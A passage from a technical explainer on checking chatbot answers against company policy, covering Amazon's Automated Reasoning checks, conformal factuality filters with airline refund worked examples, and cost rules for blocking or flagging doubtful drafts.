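An and colleagues built a larger test from ConditionalQA, a public collection of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They took 391 questions with answers, covering 59 documents, and edited some of the answers to make incorrect versions. Removing a condition produced a Satisfiable item, reversing an answer produced an Invalid one, and merging contradictory answers produced an Impossible one. Including questions that the documents don't answer, the test had 563 items, of which 377 were Valid. The service translated the documents into rules, and nobody vetted the rules.

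Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so every method judged each item three times, making 1,689 decisions. The 10 wrong approvals and 169 correct approvals reported earlier for Amazon's service come from its strict setting, which requires all three translations to agree. With that setting, the service failed to approve the other 962 correct answers.

| Method | Soundness | Wrong approval rate | Precision | Recall |
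|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Model judge, three verdicts agree | 98.2% | 5.4% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Model judge, one verdict with extended thinking | 97.1% | 8.8% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, by parts of the answer | 95.0% | 15.2% | 90.4% | 70.6% |
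| MiniCheck | 88.5% | 34.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole answer | 83.8% | 49.1% | 78.3% | 87.6% |

The model judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 with instructions written for this task. FACTS Grounding, a published set of instructions for having a language model judge whether a document supports an answer, was also run with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

LINC also translates text into logic, but it takes several translations from a single model and uses the majority verdict. It wrongly approved only one answer, which makes it the soundest method in the table. However, it couldn't produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases, compared with 5 for Amazon's service, and it approved fewer than half as many correct answers as that service. The November 2025 version of Bayless and colleagues' paper, which did not test LINC, said existing approaches could not reach 99% soundness. The later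 version drops that claim.

Requiring agreement between translations explains only part of the low recall. Using a single translation still missed 72% of the correct answers. Requiring three translations to agree instead of using one removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones, or about nine correct approvals for each wrong one.

The table doesn't show whether a solver is better than a language model at checking answers against written rules. Requiring three model verdicts to agree performs much like using the solver with one translation, with slightly more approvals, both right and wrong. The strict solver makes far fewer wrong approvals than either, but An and colleagues did not test equally strict model judges, for example by requiring five or ten verdicts to agree.

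They did test what happens when the judges get the translated rules instead of the original document. On the 522 items used for the November version, wrong approvals by three judges that had to agree fell from 5.0% to 3.5%, and recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. Some of the service's caution may therefore come from the translated rules rather than the solver. On the same items, the strict solver had a wrong-approval rate of 2.5% and recall of 15.6%, so its trade-off was similar in both versions of the test.

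### "Up to 99% accuracy"

AWS has described the service to customers in stronger terms. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promises a verifiable proof that a model's response is accurate. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and the launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), repeats the figure. Neither 2025 announcement defines accuracy or describes a test.

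Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are right. In the ConditionalQA-logic test, the strict setting's accuracy was 42.4%, while approving everything would have scored 67%. "Detecting correct responses" sounds more like recall, which was 14.9%. At 99% recall, the service would have approved about 1,120 of the correct answers instead of 169. Its soundness and the share of bad answers it stopped (98.2%) do come close to 99%. AWS made its 99% claim before An and colleagues published their results, so the claim may rest on another test. Even so, a buyer could easily read it as a promise that the service will recognise nearly all correct answers.

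AWS's technical pages also differ on how certain a Valid result is. *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding*, a reference page for programmers, defines a Valid claim as "definitively true", with no possible alternative interpretations. On its concepts page, AWS warns that the translation may contain errors because language models produce it, and that a Valid result covers only the translated claims.

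### What vetting changed at an airline

An and colleagues used Ryanair's refund policy to measure the effect of vetting the rules. They made one set of rules automatically and had people revise another over several hours. They ran the service with each set on 62 test items. The items included statements copied from the policy, as well as questions and answers written by a language model or by three people. People decided the correct finding for each item.

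| | Without vetting | With vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 11 of 44 | 20 of 44 |
| Incorrect answers approved | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Soundness | 96.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 25% | 45.5% |

Vetting improved both soundness and recall, whereas requiring translations to agree improves soundness but lowers recall. This makes vetting attractive despite the work involved. But 18 incorrect answers are too few to establish a low error rate. Also, only about a third of the items were hidden from the people revising the rules, who may have fixed problems specific to the items they saw.

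One of the problems they found involved passengers who had been denied boarding. The policy begins with a general statement that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund. Much later, it lists exceptions. The automatic translation turned these passages into separate rules:

- if the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, no refund is due
- if the airline denied the passenger boarding, a refund is due

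A passenger denied boarding on a flight that operates meets both conditions, so the rules make a refund both due and not due. When the test included a correct answer to such a passenger, the service returned the finding Impossible and displayed the two conflicting rules. The fix is to write the exception into the first rule, much as a claim record for Saver tickets has to include the exception for cancelled flights.

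Other problems needed a decision from the airline. Passengers may get a refund if their flight departs at least five hours late, but the policy is unclear on whether those who took the delayed flight still qualify. It also covers a death before the day of travel but not one on the day itself. A language model would have had to guess in both cases.

### The case for low recall

An and colleagues consider low recall acceptable in regulated industries because, when an answer isn't approved, the generator can revise it using the solver's feedback or the system can hand the customer over to a person. But wrongly approving an answer such as "you qualify at 0% interest" can do real harm, especially if the chatbot repeats it to many borrowers. They also argue that staff can spend less time reviewing answers that have passed such a strict check.

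How well this works depends on how many drafts are bad. Suppose the test's error rates applied to the 10,000 drafts in the first worked example, 500 of which were unsupported.

| Verifier | Good answers delivered | Bad answers delivered | Bad share of delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 500 | 5.0% |
| One model verdict with extended thinking | 5,225 | 44 | 0.83% |
| Three model verdicts that agree | 3,074 | 27 | 0.87% |
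| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 1,420 | 9 | 0.63% |

The strict solver delivers 35 fewer bad answers than the single model verdict, but also 3,805 fewer good ones, or about 109 good answers lost for each bad one avoided. It is worth using only if one wrong approval costs the company more than about 109 deferrals. That may be true for a lender that has to honour a mistaken offer. An airline would have to send 86% of its drafts back for revision or on to staff, and most refund questions probably don't justify that. Customers who get an answer would notice little difference between the three verifiers, since fewer than 1% of delivered answers are bad under any of them.

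The check also delays the answer. An and colleagues report that it takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, whereas Uber wanted its subject filter to take less than a tenth of a second. The service can only check complete answers, so the customer waits for the whole draft and then for the check.

The error rates may not hold for a real chatbot. An and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanical edits may not resemble the mistakes language models make. The edits may also have favoured the solver, because logic is good at finding faults such as a missing condition or a reversed conclusion. Most of the researchers work for AWS, which sells the service, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the edited data are not public.

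### What the proof leaves out

A Valid finding proves that the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises and rules. It applies to the original answer only if the answer and the rules were both translated correctly, which the system does not prove. Requiring three models to agree catches errors that only one or two of them make, but all three can misread a sentence in the same way. A correctly translated answer can also be checked against a faulty rule. In the strict test, the three translations agreed in all 10 wrong approvals.

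In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) tried to make the translation of rules safer. They point out that a rule doesn't have to match its author's intention exactly. If a company uses it to decide what to allow, the rule can be stricter than the author intended and still be safe, as long as it never allows anything the author would have refused.

Their method has a language model propose several translations, and a solver orders them from strictest to most lenient. For the airline's refunds, one candidate might require an unused Standard ticket bought within 30 days, while a more lenient one drops the word "Standard" and so adds unused Saver tickets bought within 30 days. A language model then judges only whether the policy allows refunds on the added tickets. If it answers no, the method keeps the stricter rule. Only a mistaken "yes" can make the rule unsafe, because a mistaken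 "no" leaves it stricter than necessary.

Acar and Goldweber tried this on 20 security requirements for AWS's cloud services, with experts judging the results. Their method chose a safe rule every time. Grouping equivalent translations and taking the largest group was unsafe in five cases. Having the same language model judge each candidate as a whole was also unsafe in five cases, and in six others the model rejected every candidate. They proved that their method is safe if the language model never wrongly answers "yes", but they couldn't prove that it never does. In a further 152 requirements, they found at least three unsafe choices. The results show that agreement among translations is an unreliable sign that a translation is correct. They don't give an error rate for Automated Reasoning checks, because the tests used security requirements rather than customer policies, and taking the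 largest group is a weaker rule than requiring all translations to agree.

A newer AWS service, Greenlight, applies the same kind of logic to what software agents do instead of what they write. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), it blocks access to tools by default and checks each call an agent makes against approved policies. Delta Air Lines plans to use it. A request to refund a ticket usually arrives as named fields, such as a booking number and an amount, so the check should have less free text to translate. The policy itself still has to be translated and approved.

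In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, an AWS speaker acknowledges that Greenlight's proofs hold only for the rules and the system that a company has modelled. He also calculates that a 1% error rate in an airline's 100,000 daily booking changes could leave 1,000 passengers stranded, which he considers unacceptable.

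## Setting the cut-off for removing doubtful claims

Amazon's solver returns a verdict for each claim, but many verifiers return a score, so someone has to choose the lowest acceptable score. HallDetect's cut-off is 0.5, and the railway assistant's developers chose 0.3 and 0.5 after some testing. Neither system's cut-offs come with an error rate, so an operator can't know in advance how often the verifier will pass an unsupported claim.

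Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use labelled examples to find a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to the claims in a language model's answers. Their method, conformal factuality, deletes the doubtful claims from a draft and delivers the rest, so a good answer isn't rejected because of one bad sentence.

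### A cut-off from 99 answers

The airline starts with a calibration set of n = 99 answers that its chatbot drafted to real questions. The verifier splits each answer into claims and scores each one from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the claim is more likely to be supported. Staff then compare the claims with the certified set and label each one supported or unsupported.

The system keeps only claims that score above the cut-off. For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest cut-off that would leave only supported claims. This cut-off is the highest score among the answer's unsupported claims, or 0 if it has none.

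| Calibration answer | Scores of supported claims | Scores of unsupported claims | Lowest safe cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage allowance | 0.95, 0.88 | none | 0 |
| Refund for a cancelled flight | 0.91, 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bereavement fare | 0.93, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.31 | 0.85 |

In the bereavement answer, the verifier gave a false claim a score of 0.85 and a supported claim 0.70, so any cut-off high enough to remove the false claim also removes the supported one.

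Next, the airline chooses α, the share of answers that may still contain an unsupported claim after filtering. For α = 0.1, it sorts the 99 safe cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes number

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Suppose the 90th value is 0.72. That cut-off is high enough for at least 90 of the 99 answers and too low for at most nine.

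A customer now asks about a refund, and the generator drafts an answer with five claims.

| Claim | Score | Supported? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unused Standard ticket is fully refundable within 30 days of purchase | 0.96 | yes | yes |
| This ticket qualifies, because the customer bought it 12 days ago | 0.83 | yes | yes |
| The refund goes to the card that paid | 0.69 | yes | no |
| The customer can claim on the website | 0.58 | no | no |
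| The money arrives within two weeks | 0.22 | no | no |

The customer receives the first two claims. The filter removed both unsupported claims and a correct one about the card. When the chatbot is live, nobody fills in the "Supported?" column, so the airline doesn't see that the filter removed a correct claim.

If at least 90 of the 99 answers had contained no unsupported claims, the 90th value would have been 0 and the filter would have removed almost nothing. An airline whose drafts are unsupported only 5% of the time, as in the first worked example of error rates, already meets a 90% target without a filter. For the filter to be useful, the airline would need a stricter target, which takes more labelled answers. With 99 answers, the smallest usable α is 0.01. The formula then picks the 99th value, so the worst answer in the set determines the cut-off. An α of 0.001 needs at least 999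 answers. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the only way to keep the guarantee is to delete every claim.

### Why the cut-off works

The proof assumes only that the new question and answer are exchangeable with the calibration ones. This means every ordering of the 100 pairs is equally likely, as if the new pair had been picked at random from all of them. Calibration questions from a quiet January are probably not exchangeable with a new question asked during a strike in July.

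Let q be the chosen cut-off and r the new answer's own lowest safe cut-off, which nobody knows because nobody has labelled its claims.

1. Sort all 100 safe cut-offs, including r, from lowest to highest. By exchangeability, r is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90.
2. If r is in the first 90, at most 89 calibration values come before it. The 90th calibration value is therefore at least as high as r, so r ≤ q.
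3. Every unsupported claim in the new answer scores r or less. The system keeps only claims that score above q, so if r ≤ q, no unsupported claim remains.

The chance that every remaining claim is supported is therefore at least 90%. In general, it is at least ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1), which is never below 1 − α. If no two answers have the same safe cut-off, the chance is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the method is hardly stricter than necessary. Ties can only raise the chance, but they lead to extra deletions.

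The proof does not require the scores to be good. A verifier that scored claims at random would have the same guarantee, because the calibration controls the errors, but its cut-off would have to be so high that few claims survived. Better scores allow more of the answer to be kept.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions each from collections of biographies, Google searches and competition mathematics. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many of them contained the claim. In the biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to 80%. For the searches, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by 15 points. For mathematics, removing only 10% of the claims produced the same gain.

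Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims using Google, so they tested whether each claim was true, not whether a certified set supported it. The proof works for either standard, but an operator has to label its own calibration answers by the standard it means to enforce. They also counted subjective statements as acceptable, and an airline that did the same might let through "Our refund policy is generous" with no certified claim to support it.

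### What the 90% covers

VALID's bound holds for every prompt an attacker might type, but conformal factuality's guarantee is an average over questions like those in the calibration set. An attacker who searches for prompts that produce convincing false claims isn't drawing questions at random, so the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to those prompts.

An average can also hide poor results on one subject. If 80% of the airline's questions are about baggage and 20% are about refunds, a 90% average could mean that 95% of baggage answers are free of unsupported claims but only 70% of refund answers are.

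The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but the airline has only one, which may be unrepresentative. With 99 calibration answers and no ties, the true rate for the resulting cut-off varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, and the measured rate had a standard deviation of nine points, partly because they tested on so few answers.

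"Supported" here means supported in the opinion of whoever labelled the calibration set. Chen and colleagues had a language model, gpt-5-nano, label the set and compared its labels with those of two graduate students on 200 claims. The model agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77.0% of the claims, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. The model did as well as a person would have, but a customer reading the answer may well disagree with the model's labels or a person's.

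Deleting claims also leaves fragments that have to be merged into readable text. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for this, and their guarantee covers the finished text only if the merging neither adds nor drops claims.

### Answers with nothing left

An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much this matters. They had Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini answer 60 questions from each of three collections after up to three rounds of searching for evidence. The ranges below cover the six combinations of model and collection.

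| | Without a filter | With a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported claim | 55.60–76.03% | 95.80–97.20% |
| Claims kept | all | 4.41–31.09% |
| Answers with at least one claim left | all | 9.70–51.40% |

The results in the first row look better than the answers a user would have seen. In the emptiest combination, only 9.70% of answers kept any claim. The lowest rate of unsupported claims in the table was 2.80% of all answers, and none of those answers was empty. So in the emptiest combination, at least 29% of the non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim, and the figure could be as high as 43%. Without a filter, it was between 24% and 44%. The filter met its target in that combination mainly by emptying about nine answers in ten, and there is no clear sign that the remaining answers were more reliable than before.

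This is the same trouble as with soundness, which a verifier can maximise by approving nothing.

Rehman and Yeh's set-up probably removed more claims than necessary. They calibrated on 30 answers at a time, and ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the whole set determined the cut-off. Their scores also came from embedding similarity, which is poor at catching false claims. A larger calibration set and a better scorer should allow more claims to be kept.

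Chen and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale in March 2026, using 601 biographies, 1,050 mathematics problems and 1,000 search questions. They gave the generator a reference text that contained or implied the answer, so an empty answer was always a failure. They also looked for answers that were vacuous but not empty, such as "Refund rules depend on the ticket", which is true but unhelpful. To find these, they measured whether a filtered answer still had enough correct information to answer the question. At high targets, all the scorers they compared on the biographies kept few of the true claims.

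An operator could relax the target by requiring, say, 80% of the remaining claims to be supported instead of all of them. The same proof works with a small change. Mohri and Hashimoto tried this and found that it gained little.

Better scores help more, but they don't require a bigger model. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen3 scorers and found that the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, did as well as the one with 32 billion. Models gave more useful scores when asked for a number rather than a yes or no, and averaging five scores for the same claim also helped. Having the model reason step by step did not reliably help.

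In this study, small entailment models matched or beat language models on biographies, but the language models kept more of the true claims on mathematics. This fits the earlier finding that entailment models struggle when support takes several steps. The hundredfold saving in computation is also larger than the paper's own estimates, which put the smallest entailment model at about 1/29 of the computation of gpt-oss-20b and 1/67 of that of Qwen3-8B. That is still a large saving for a check that has to run on every claim.

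### Different cut-offs for different questions

A single cut-off applies the same standard to an easy question about baggage and a hard one about bereavement fares. The proof doesn't require a single cut-off, so an operator who can predict which questions are risky can set a stricter one for those.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, start from a doubt score u(c), which is high when a claim c is likely to be wrong. They divide the calibration answers into two parts. On the first part, they train a small neural network to predict from the wording of a question x how much doubt its claims can safely have, written τ(x). On the second part, they calibrate a single number q, and the system keeps a claim if

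u(c) / τ(x) ≤ q.

Suppose q is 0.9, and the network predicts 0.6 for a baggage question and 0.2 for one about bereavement fares. The system then keeps baggage claims with doubt scores up to 0.54, but keeps claims about bereavement fares only if they score 0.18 or less.

The overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly. The network is fixed before the second part is used, so it treats the answers in that part and the new answer the same way, and they remain exchangeable. Poor predictions only make the error rates more uneven between subjects.

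The researchers tested this on 300 answers in each of eight categories, aiming for 80% of answers to contain no false claims. With one cut-off for all categories, the share of Gemma-3 12B's answers that met this standard ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for films, and the categories differed from the target by 6.45 percentage points on average. Prompt-dependent cut-offs reduced the average difference to 0.85 points, although the system was not given each question's category.

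The customer would hardly notice a difference in length, because the method redistributes the deletions without reducing them much. It still removed 80.7% of the correct claims, compared with 81.3% with a single cut-off.

An operator with only a few well-defined subjects can use a simpler method and calibrate the cut-off for each one separately. In the same test, this reduced the average miss to 0.50 points. The airline would need a labelled set for every subject, which is manageable for baggage and refunds but not for hundreds of subjects.

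An exact guarantee for each individual question is impossible without further assumptions, as Ye, Pan and Li (2026) note in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, so tuning the cut-off cannot provide one. Most questions turn up only once, so an operator has to assume that answers to similar questions go wrong at similar rates. Ye and colleagues' method adapts to features of the question, but it returns a set of answers, at least one of which is probably correct, and a customer would still have to work out which one.

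### When the data change

Uneven error rates matter more when the mix of questions changes. Suppose that after the airline's filter runs, 95% of baggage answers and 70% of refund answers contain no unsupported claims. If a strike raises the share of questions about refunds from a fifth to half, the average falls from 90% to 82.5%, although neither the generator nor the verifier has changed.

The standard repair gives each calibration answer a weight,

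w(x) = (how common question x is now) / (how common it was in the calibration set).

If 80 of 100 calibration answers are about baggage and 20 are about refunds, but new questions are split evenly between the two, each baggage answer gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each refund answer gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The operator then picks a cut-off high enough for 90% of the total weight, including the new answer's weight, rather than 90% of the answers. CoFact, a method for data that keep shifting, estimates these weights as new questions arrive, so it does not require the calibration questions to resemble today's.

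With weighting, the 20 refund answers account for half the total weight, so the set is only about as informative as 64 equally weighted answers. The weights also have to be estimated, and the guarantee is only as good as the estimates. Most importantly, weighting corrects for a change in the *questions*. It can't help if the generator starts making kinds of mistakes that don't appear in the calibration answers.

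Chen and colleagues tested such changes. In one test, they calibrated on 50 labelled GPT-4 answers from Mohri and Hashimoto's study, then filtered answers from smaller models. The share of answers without a false claim fell below the target, especially at high targets and most of all in mathematics. When they calibrated on 50 of the smaller model's own answers, the shortfall largely disappeared. With Qwen3-4B, some entailment scorers seemed to meet the target despite the change, but they did so by deleting many more true claims. With Llama-3.2-3B, even those scorers fell short. An airline that replaces its generator should therefore label a new calibration set, even if the new generator is better.

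In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with false ones that gpt-5-nano had written to look plausible. The share of clean answers fell sharply as they replaced more claims. This is a harsh test because one false claim spoils an answer. It resembles what would happen if someone planted misleading text where the generator could find it.

Putting false claims into the calibration set as well restored the guarantee. With 25% in both sets, the share of clean answers returned to the target, but many more answers were empty. With only 10% in the calibration set, that share stayed far below the target. The operator would need to know in advance how many planted claims to expect, and even then calibration can only raise the cut-off, because the scorer still can't tell the planted claims from the true ones.

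### Claims that depend on one another

Conformal factuality treats an answer as correct if each of its claims is correct. That is reasonable for a list of facts about a person, but less so for an argument. Suppose a draft contains "Your ticket is a Standard ticket", with a score of 0.60, and "So you can have a full refund", with a score of 0.85. A cut-off of 0.72 deletes the premise and keeps the conclusion. The customer is promised a refund without being told that it depends on having a Standard ticket, so they have no chance to reply that the ticket is actually a Saver.

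Something similar happened in Mohri and Hashimoto's mathematics test. GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1, and it got the middle term wrong. The filter correctly removed that step and the total, which left two correct terms but no final answer.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, coherent factuality, in 2025, which *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes and builds on. The system builds a graph linking each claim to the claims it relies on. The filter may keep a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim relies on, and calibration works on these connected groups instead of single claims. The guarantee becomes that every remaining claim is correct and follows from earlier claims, the question or accepted facts.

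One version also raises the score of a premise that supports confident conclusions. A claim's new score is

(1 − β) × (its own score) + β × (the median score of the claims that rely on it).

With β = 0.5, the premise about the Standard ticket gets a score of 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.725. If the cut-off were still 0.72, the filter would keep both sentences. In practice, the airline would have to recalibrate because the scores have changed. It would also have to watch for wrong but high-scoring conclusions that raise a wrong premise above the cut-off.

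Mo and colleagues' own system checks each step of a scientific answer as the model writes it. When a step fails, the model tries again from the verified steps. With a target of 90%, they report that 91.7% of the system's output was scientifically valid. This is weak evidence for coherent factuality itself, because retrying accounts for some of the result. The paper also gives two different scores for GPT-4 on the same physics benchmark, 43.5% and 45.8%, so its comparisons with other models may be unreliable.

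The graph is the method's weak spot, because nobody has a perfect record of which claims depend on which, and a language model usually has to draw the links. If the model misses the link between the ticket type and the refund, the filter can again keep the conclusion without its premise. The filter also can only delete claims, so it can remove a conclusion that has lost its premise but can't supply the premise.

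### Choosing among whole answers

Conformal factuality deletes claims from a single draft, whether it uses one cut-off, prompt-dependent cut-offs, weights or a graph. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, instead change which draft the user gets. Their method has four steps:

1. The generator drafts M answers to the same question.
2. A language model scores each claim on the assumption that the earlier claims are correct, and the system multiplies these scores to get one for the whole answer.
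3. The system discards every answer that scores below the cut-off.
4. It picks at random from the remaining answers, with a certain chance of declining to answer instead.

If m of the M drafts pass, the chance of declining is

β / [β + (1 − β) m/M],

where β is a small number that the operator sets. Emmenegger and colleagues used M = 20 and β = 0.1.

| Drafts that pass, out of 20 | Chance of declining |
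|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 8 | 22% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 0 | 100% |

The system declines one time in ten even when all the drafts pass, because the proof requires that a safe fallback always be available.

Calibration needs a label for every draft. If b of the m passing drafts contain an unsupported claim, the risk for that question is

(1 − β)(b/M) / [β + (1 − β) m/M].

The operator chooses the lowest cut-off at which the risks for the n calibration questions, plus 1 for the new question, add up to no more than α(n + 1). With 99 questions and α = 0.1, the calibration risks may add up to at most 9, which matches the nine calibration answers that the simpler method could leave uncleaned. A slightly higher cut-off can remove a good draft before a bad one and so raise the risk, so for each cut-off the method uses the highest risk found at that cut-off or any stricter one.

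Emmenegger and colleagues compared this with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.3-70B as the generator. Both methods met their targets. In mathematics, the filter very often left solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%, since a solution with a missing step rarely gets to the answer. Choosing among whole answers lost much less. Among the problems the system answered, the share of complete solutions rose with the target.

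For biographies, however, the new method scored lower than the filter when refusals counted, because GPT-5.4, the judge, rated a heavily cut biography above "I don't know". The biographies the new method delivered were also slightly less likely to be entirely correct. If the generator knows little about a person, all 20 drafts may be wrong, and choosing among them doesn't help. Emmenegger and colleagues point out that real users might weigh a refusal differently from a language model, and that the right weight depends on the setting.

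Whole answers look like the better choice for the airline's refund questions, because a half-answer can mislead. But the model would have to write 20 drafts for every question, and the verifier would have to score them all before the customer saw anything. Staff would also have to label 1,980 answers for a calibration set of 99 questions.

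## Blocking, flagging, rewriting or trying again

The best action for a draft depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how serious an error would be, and how customers react to warnings and refusals. A verdict or score alone isn't enough to choose the action.

Suppose two customers write to the airline. One asks whether refunds are taxable, which is outside the chatbot's subject, and the generator drafts a confident paragraph about income tax. The other asks about an unused Standard ticket bought 12 days ago. The draft says that the ticket is refundable, which the certified set supports, and that the money will arrive within two weeks, which the set doesn't cover.

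| Action | Customer with the tax question | Customer with the refund question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Reads the paragraph on tax | Reads the whole draft | Customers may act on an error |
| Block | "I can't help with that" | "I can't help with that" | The second customer loses a correct answer |
| Flag | Reads the paragraph with a warning | Reads the draft with the two-week promise marked as unconfirmed | The error still gets out, and some good answers look doubtful |
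| Rewrite | "I can only answer questions about flights, fares and baggage" | "Your ticket is refundable. I have no information on how long the payment takes" | A delay, and possibly new errors |
| Regenerate | Probably gets another paragraph on tax, if one passes | Gets a new draft, perhaps without the promise | A delay, and another chance for an error to pass |
| Hand over | Hears from a person that the airline gives no tax advice | Gets the refund confirmed by a person, who looks up the payment time | Staff time and a wait |

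### A rule based on costs

Let p be the chance that a draft contains an error, meaning an unsupported claim. Suppose the airline estimates that a delivered error costs 50 units on average and that blocking a good answer costs 2. Flagging a good answer costs 0.5, because some customers will ring to check it. A flag on a bad answer averts 40% of the harm, and blocking a bad answer costs nothing. The expected costs are

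- deliver: 50p
- flag: 30p + 0.5(1 − p)
- block: 2(1 − p)

Delivering has a lower expected loss than flagging if 20p < 0.5(1 − p), which means p is below 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%. Flagging has a lower expected loss than blocking if 30p < 1.5(1 − p), which means p is below 1.5/31.5, or about 4.8%. The airline should deliver drafts with a risk below 2.4%, flag those between 2.4% and 4.8%, and block the rest.

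For other costs, let E be the cost of a delivered error, B the cost of blocking a good answer, F the cost of flagging one, and h the share of harm that a flag averts. The two boundaries are

- between delivering and flagging: F / (F + hE)
- between flagging and blocking: (B − F) / [B − F + (1 − h)E]

| Change to the assumptions | Deliver below | Flag | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 2.4–4.8% | 4.8% |
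| An error costs 500 | 0.25% | 0.25–0.5% | 0.5% |
| An error costs 10 | 11% | 11–20% | 20% |
| Blocking a good answer costs 5 | 2.4% | 2.4–13% | 13% |
| A flag averts 60% of the harm | 1.6% | 1.6–7.0% | 7.0% |
| A flag averts 10% of the harm | 3.8% | never | 3.8% |

Flagging is worthwhile only if F is less than hB, however harmful an error is. With B = 2 and F = 0.5, the airline should use flags only if a flag averts more than a quarter of the harm.

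The rule also works only if p is a real probability. A score of 0.95 doesn't mean that 5% of such drafts are wrong, so staff would have to label a sample of drafts in each score range and count the errors. A verifier that only passes or stops drafts gives two values of p. For the hypothetical verifier in the first worked example, these were 0.55% for the drafts it passed and 49% for those it stopped, so the airline would never flag anything.

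The choice between blocking and flagging is closer for Amazon's strict solver because it stops so many good answers. If 5% of all drafts are unsupported, only 5.7% of the drafts it stops are unsupported, which is barely enough to justify blocking them. If 4% of all drafts are unsupported, the share among stopped drafts falls to 4.6%, and the airline should deliver those drafts with a flag.

### Whether readers heed a flag

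The assumption that a flag averts 40% of the harm is optimistic for a general warning, since a reader can doubt an answer and still act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments in which people used AI for tasks such as choosing a car or making a diagnosis. It separates three effects that a warning might have: readers may doubt the answer, check it, or stop relying on it.

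General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In one study, medical students took as much diagnostic advice from ChatGPT whether or not they saw a notice that it can make mistakes. In another, a warning about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the particular falsehoods they read.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar result for chatbots that flatter their users. Detailed labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but no label reliably made them less likely to follow its advice. Flattery may work differently from a false statement about refunds, because people enjoy being flattered. Still, these results suggest that a standing notice under every reply would prevent much less than a quarter of the harm.

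Specific flags look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI system tends to fail. Citing sources also helped, probably because it makes checking easier, but explanations without sources sometimes led people to trust both right and wrong answers. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) compared tailored warnings with a standard warning and no warning. Participants with tailored warnings answered 89% of questions correctly when the AI's answer contained minor inventions and 81% when it contained major ones, the best results of the three groups. But people taking a test probably read warnings more carefully than customers in a hurry do.

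For the airline, a useful flag would mark the two-week promise itself, explain that the fare rules don't mention payment times, and link to the refunds page.

Flags may also make readers trust unflagged text too much. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested this with labels on AI-generated images in a survey of 1,354 people. The labels reduced belief in false claims shown with labelled images, but they also reduced belief in true claims shown with them and increased belief in false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made images. These labels showed only where an image came from. The side effect could be larger for flags that mark doubtful claims, because they give readers a better reason to trust unmarked text.

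A small side effect could cancel the benefit of flagging. Suppose the airline flags 500 answers, 3.5% of which contain an error, and delivers 9,000 others without a flag, 0.5% of which contain an error. Under the original costs, the flags save about 109 units. But if customers treat a missing flag as a guarantee, and this makes each unflagged error 5% more harmful, the added harm is about 113 units.

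### How customers take a refusal

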